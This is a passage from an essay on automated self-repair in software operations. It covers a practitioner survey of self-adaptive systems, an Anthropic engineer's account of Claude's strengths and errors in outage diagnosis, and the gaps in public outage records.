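*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of practitioners about self-adaptation, the researchers' term for software that monitors and changes another system, which includes self-repair. The researchers invited 355 people and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries between late 2020 and mid-2022. The results below come from the 100 respondents who had worked with a self-adaptive system. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional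 networks, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

Most of the automation was fairly modest. Participants mentioned scaling (adding or removing capacity) 36 times, reconfiguration 25 times and restarting or redeploying 7 times when describing how their systems made changes. In 12 cases, people made the change themselves after an alert. Nineteen participants said their systems were mostly fully automated, 31 said semi-automated, 47 said a mixture, and one chose "other" and wrote that the system was fully automated until the first incident.

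The benefits they named most often were better performance and robustness, lower costs, and less work for engineers or a better experience for users. Seventy-five of the 100 had difficulties at least sometimes, mainly in designing a reliable system and in tuning and debugging it.

Fifty-two participants had faced risks at least sometimes, and 48 had faced them rarely or never. The question did not distinguish actual harm from feared harm, so 52 percent is not an accident rate. Several written answers closely match the theory and the case reports. One participant mentioned oscillations that never settle. Another wrote that "a sequence of perfectly acceptable self-adaptive automatic actions" can cause an outage worse than the original problem. Others listed wrong thresholds, data loss and security exposures.

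Weyns and colleagues asked how people made sure they could trust these systems, but not how much they trusted them. Of the 91 who gave usable answers, 58 mentioned extensive testing, 27 monitoring and alerts while the system runs, and 22 human supervision. Only three mentioned verification, and at least one of those meant checks by people, so proofs like Anvil's had evidently had little influence on practice. Three described fallback measures such as automatic rollback. That is surprisingly few given how much difference undo made in the STRATUS experiment, although people may not have thought of rollback as a source of trust. Five relied on limiting what the system could do. One of them said there was "never a surprise" because users had defined every action in advance.

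The survey ended before AI agents that write their own commands were in use, so it does not cover them.

### A language model on call

Alex Palcuie keeps Anthropic's Claude models running and has used Claude to investigate outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a London conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026, he says that Claude does not fix incidents. His criticism deserves more weight than his praise because he works for the company that sells the model, but both rest on his own experience rather than on counts.

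Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve some requests began to fail, and Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images. It then found that the failing requests all contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts that had started sending them at roughly the same time. Those accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug. Repairing that bug automatically would have let the fraudulent requests succeed.

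Claude is much worse at telling causes from coincidences. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When the cache fails, the servers redo a lot of work, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graph roughly doubles just as the errors appear. Each time, Claude said that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could write the correction into its instructions, but he thinks Claude would still make the same mistake in other situations.

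An agent with permission to act on that diagnosis would have added servers and left the cache broken. Engineers added capacity in 5 of the 21 public cases that Huang and colleagues collected, so the extra servers might have helped for a while and made the diagnosis look right.

Palcuie worries that if the model handles the easy incidents, new engineers will get no practice for the hard ones, and experienced engineers will feel less pressure to prevent faults that no longer wake them up. Brown and Patterson had the same concern in 2001, when they recommended regular drills.

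His team also lets Claude draft its incident reports. The drafts are readable, but Claude settles on a single root cause too quickly, so it has to mark anything it is unsure of, and people must resolve those points before the report becomes official. Companies that skip this step will make studies like Gunawi's less reliable, because those studies depend on the causes given in the reports.

### The missing counts

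Samples of public outages depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The service with the most outages in Gunawi's sample had 23 a year, most of them reported in the company's own press releases, which the researchers took as a sign of its openness. A more secretive company with the same record would have looked far more reliable. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas public bodies investigate the failures of American cars.

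The public record also tends to omit less serious accidents, so it can't show how many automatic repairs cause harm. Suppose ten automatic repairs in a year cause outages big enough for the news. The total number of harmful repairs would be 20 if half are that serious, but 1,000 if only 1 in 100 is. The public record would look the same in both cases, but in the second it would omit 990 smaller accidents, some of which may have changed a critical function without anyone noticing.

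The claim that side effects grow with the number of managed variables has hardly been tested in the field. Gunawi and colleagues compared outages with the age of the service and found that services of every age had them. The youngest had relatively few, but the researchers suspected this was because older, larger services attract more attention. Age is also a poor proxy for the number of settings under automatic control. Weyns and colleagues piloted their questionnaire with eight people. One suggested asking how well the solutions scale, but the researchers left the questions unchanged.

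Companies that log every repair already have most of the data needed for such a test. They would also have to record how many settings each repair system controls and how those settings are coupled, and then check a random sample of repairs for side effects. Random selection is important because operators who look only at repairs that caused complaints will miss damage nobody has noticed.
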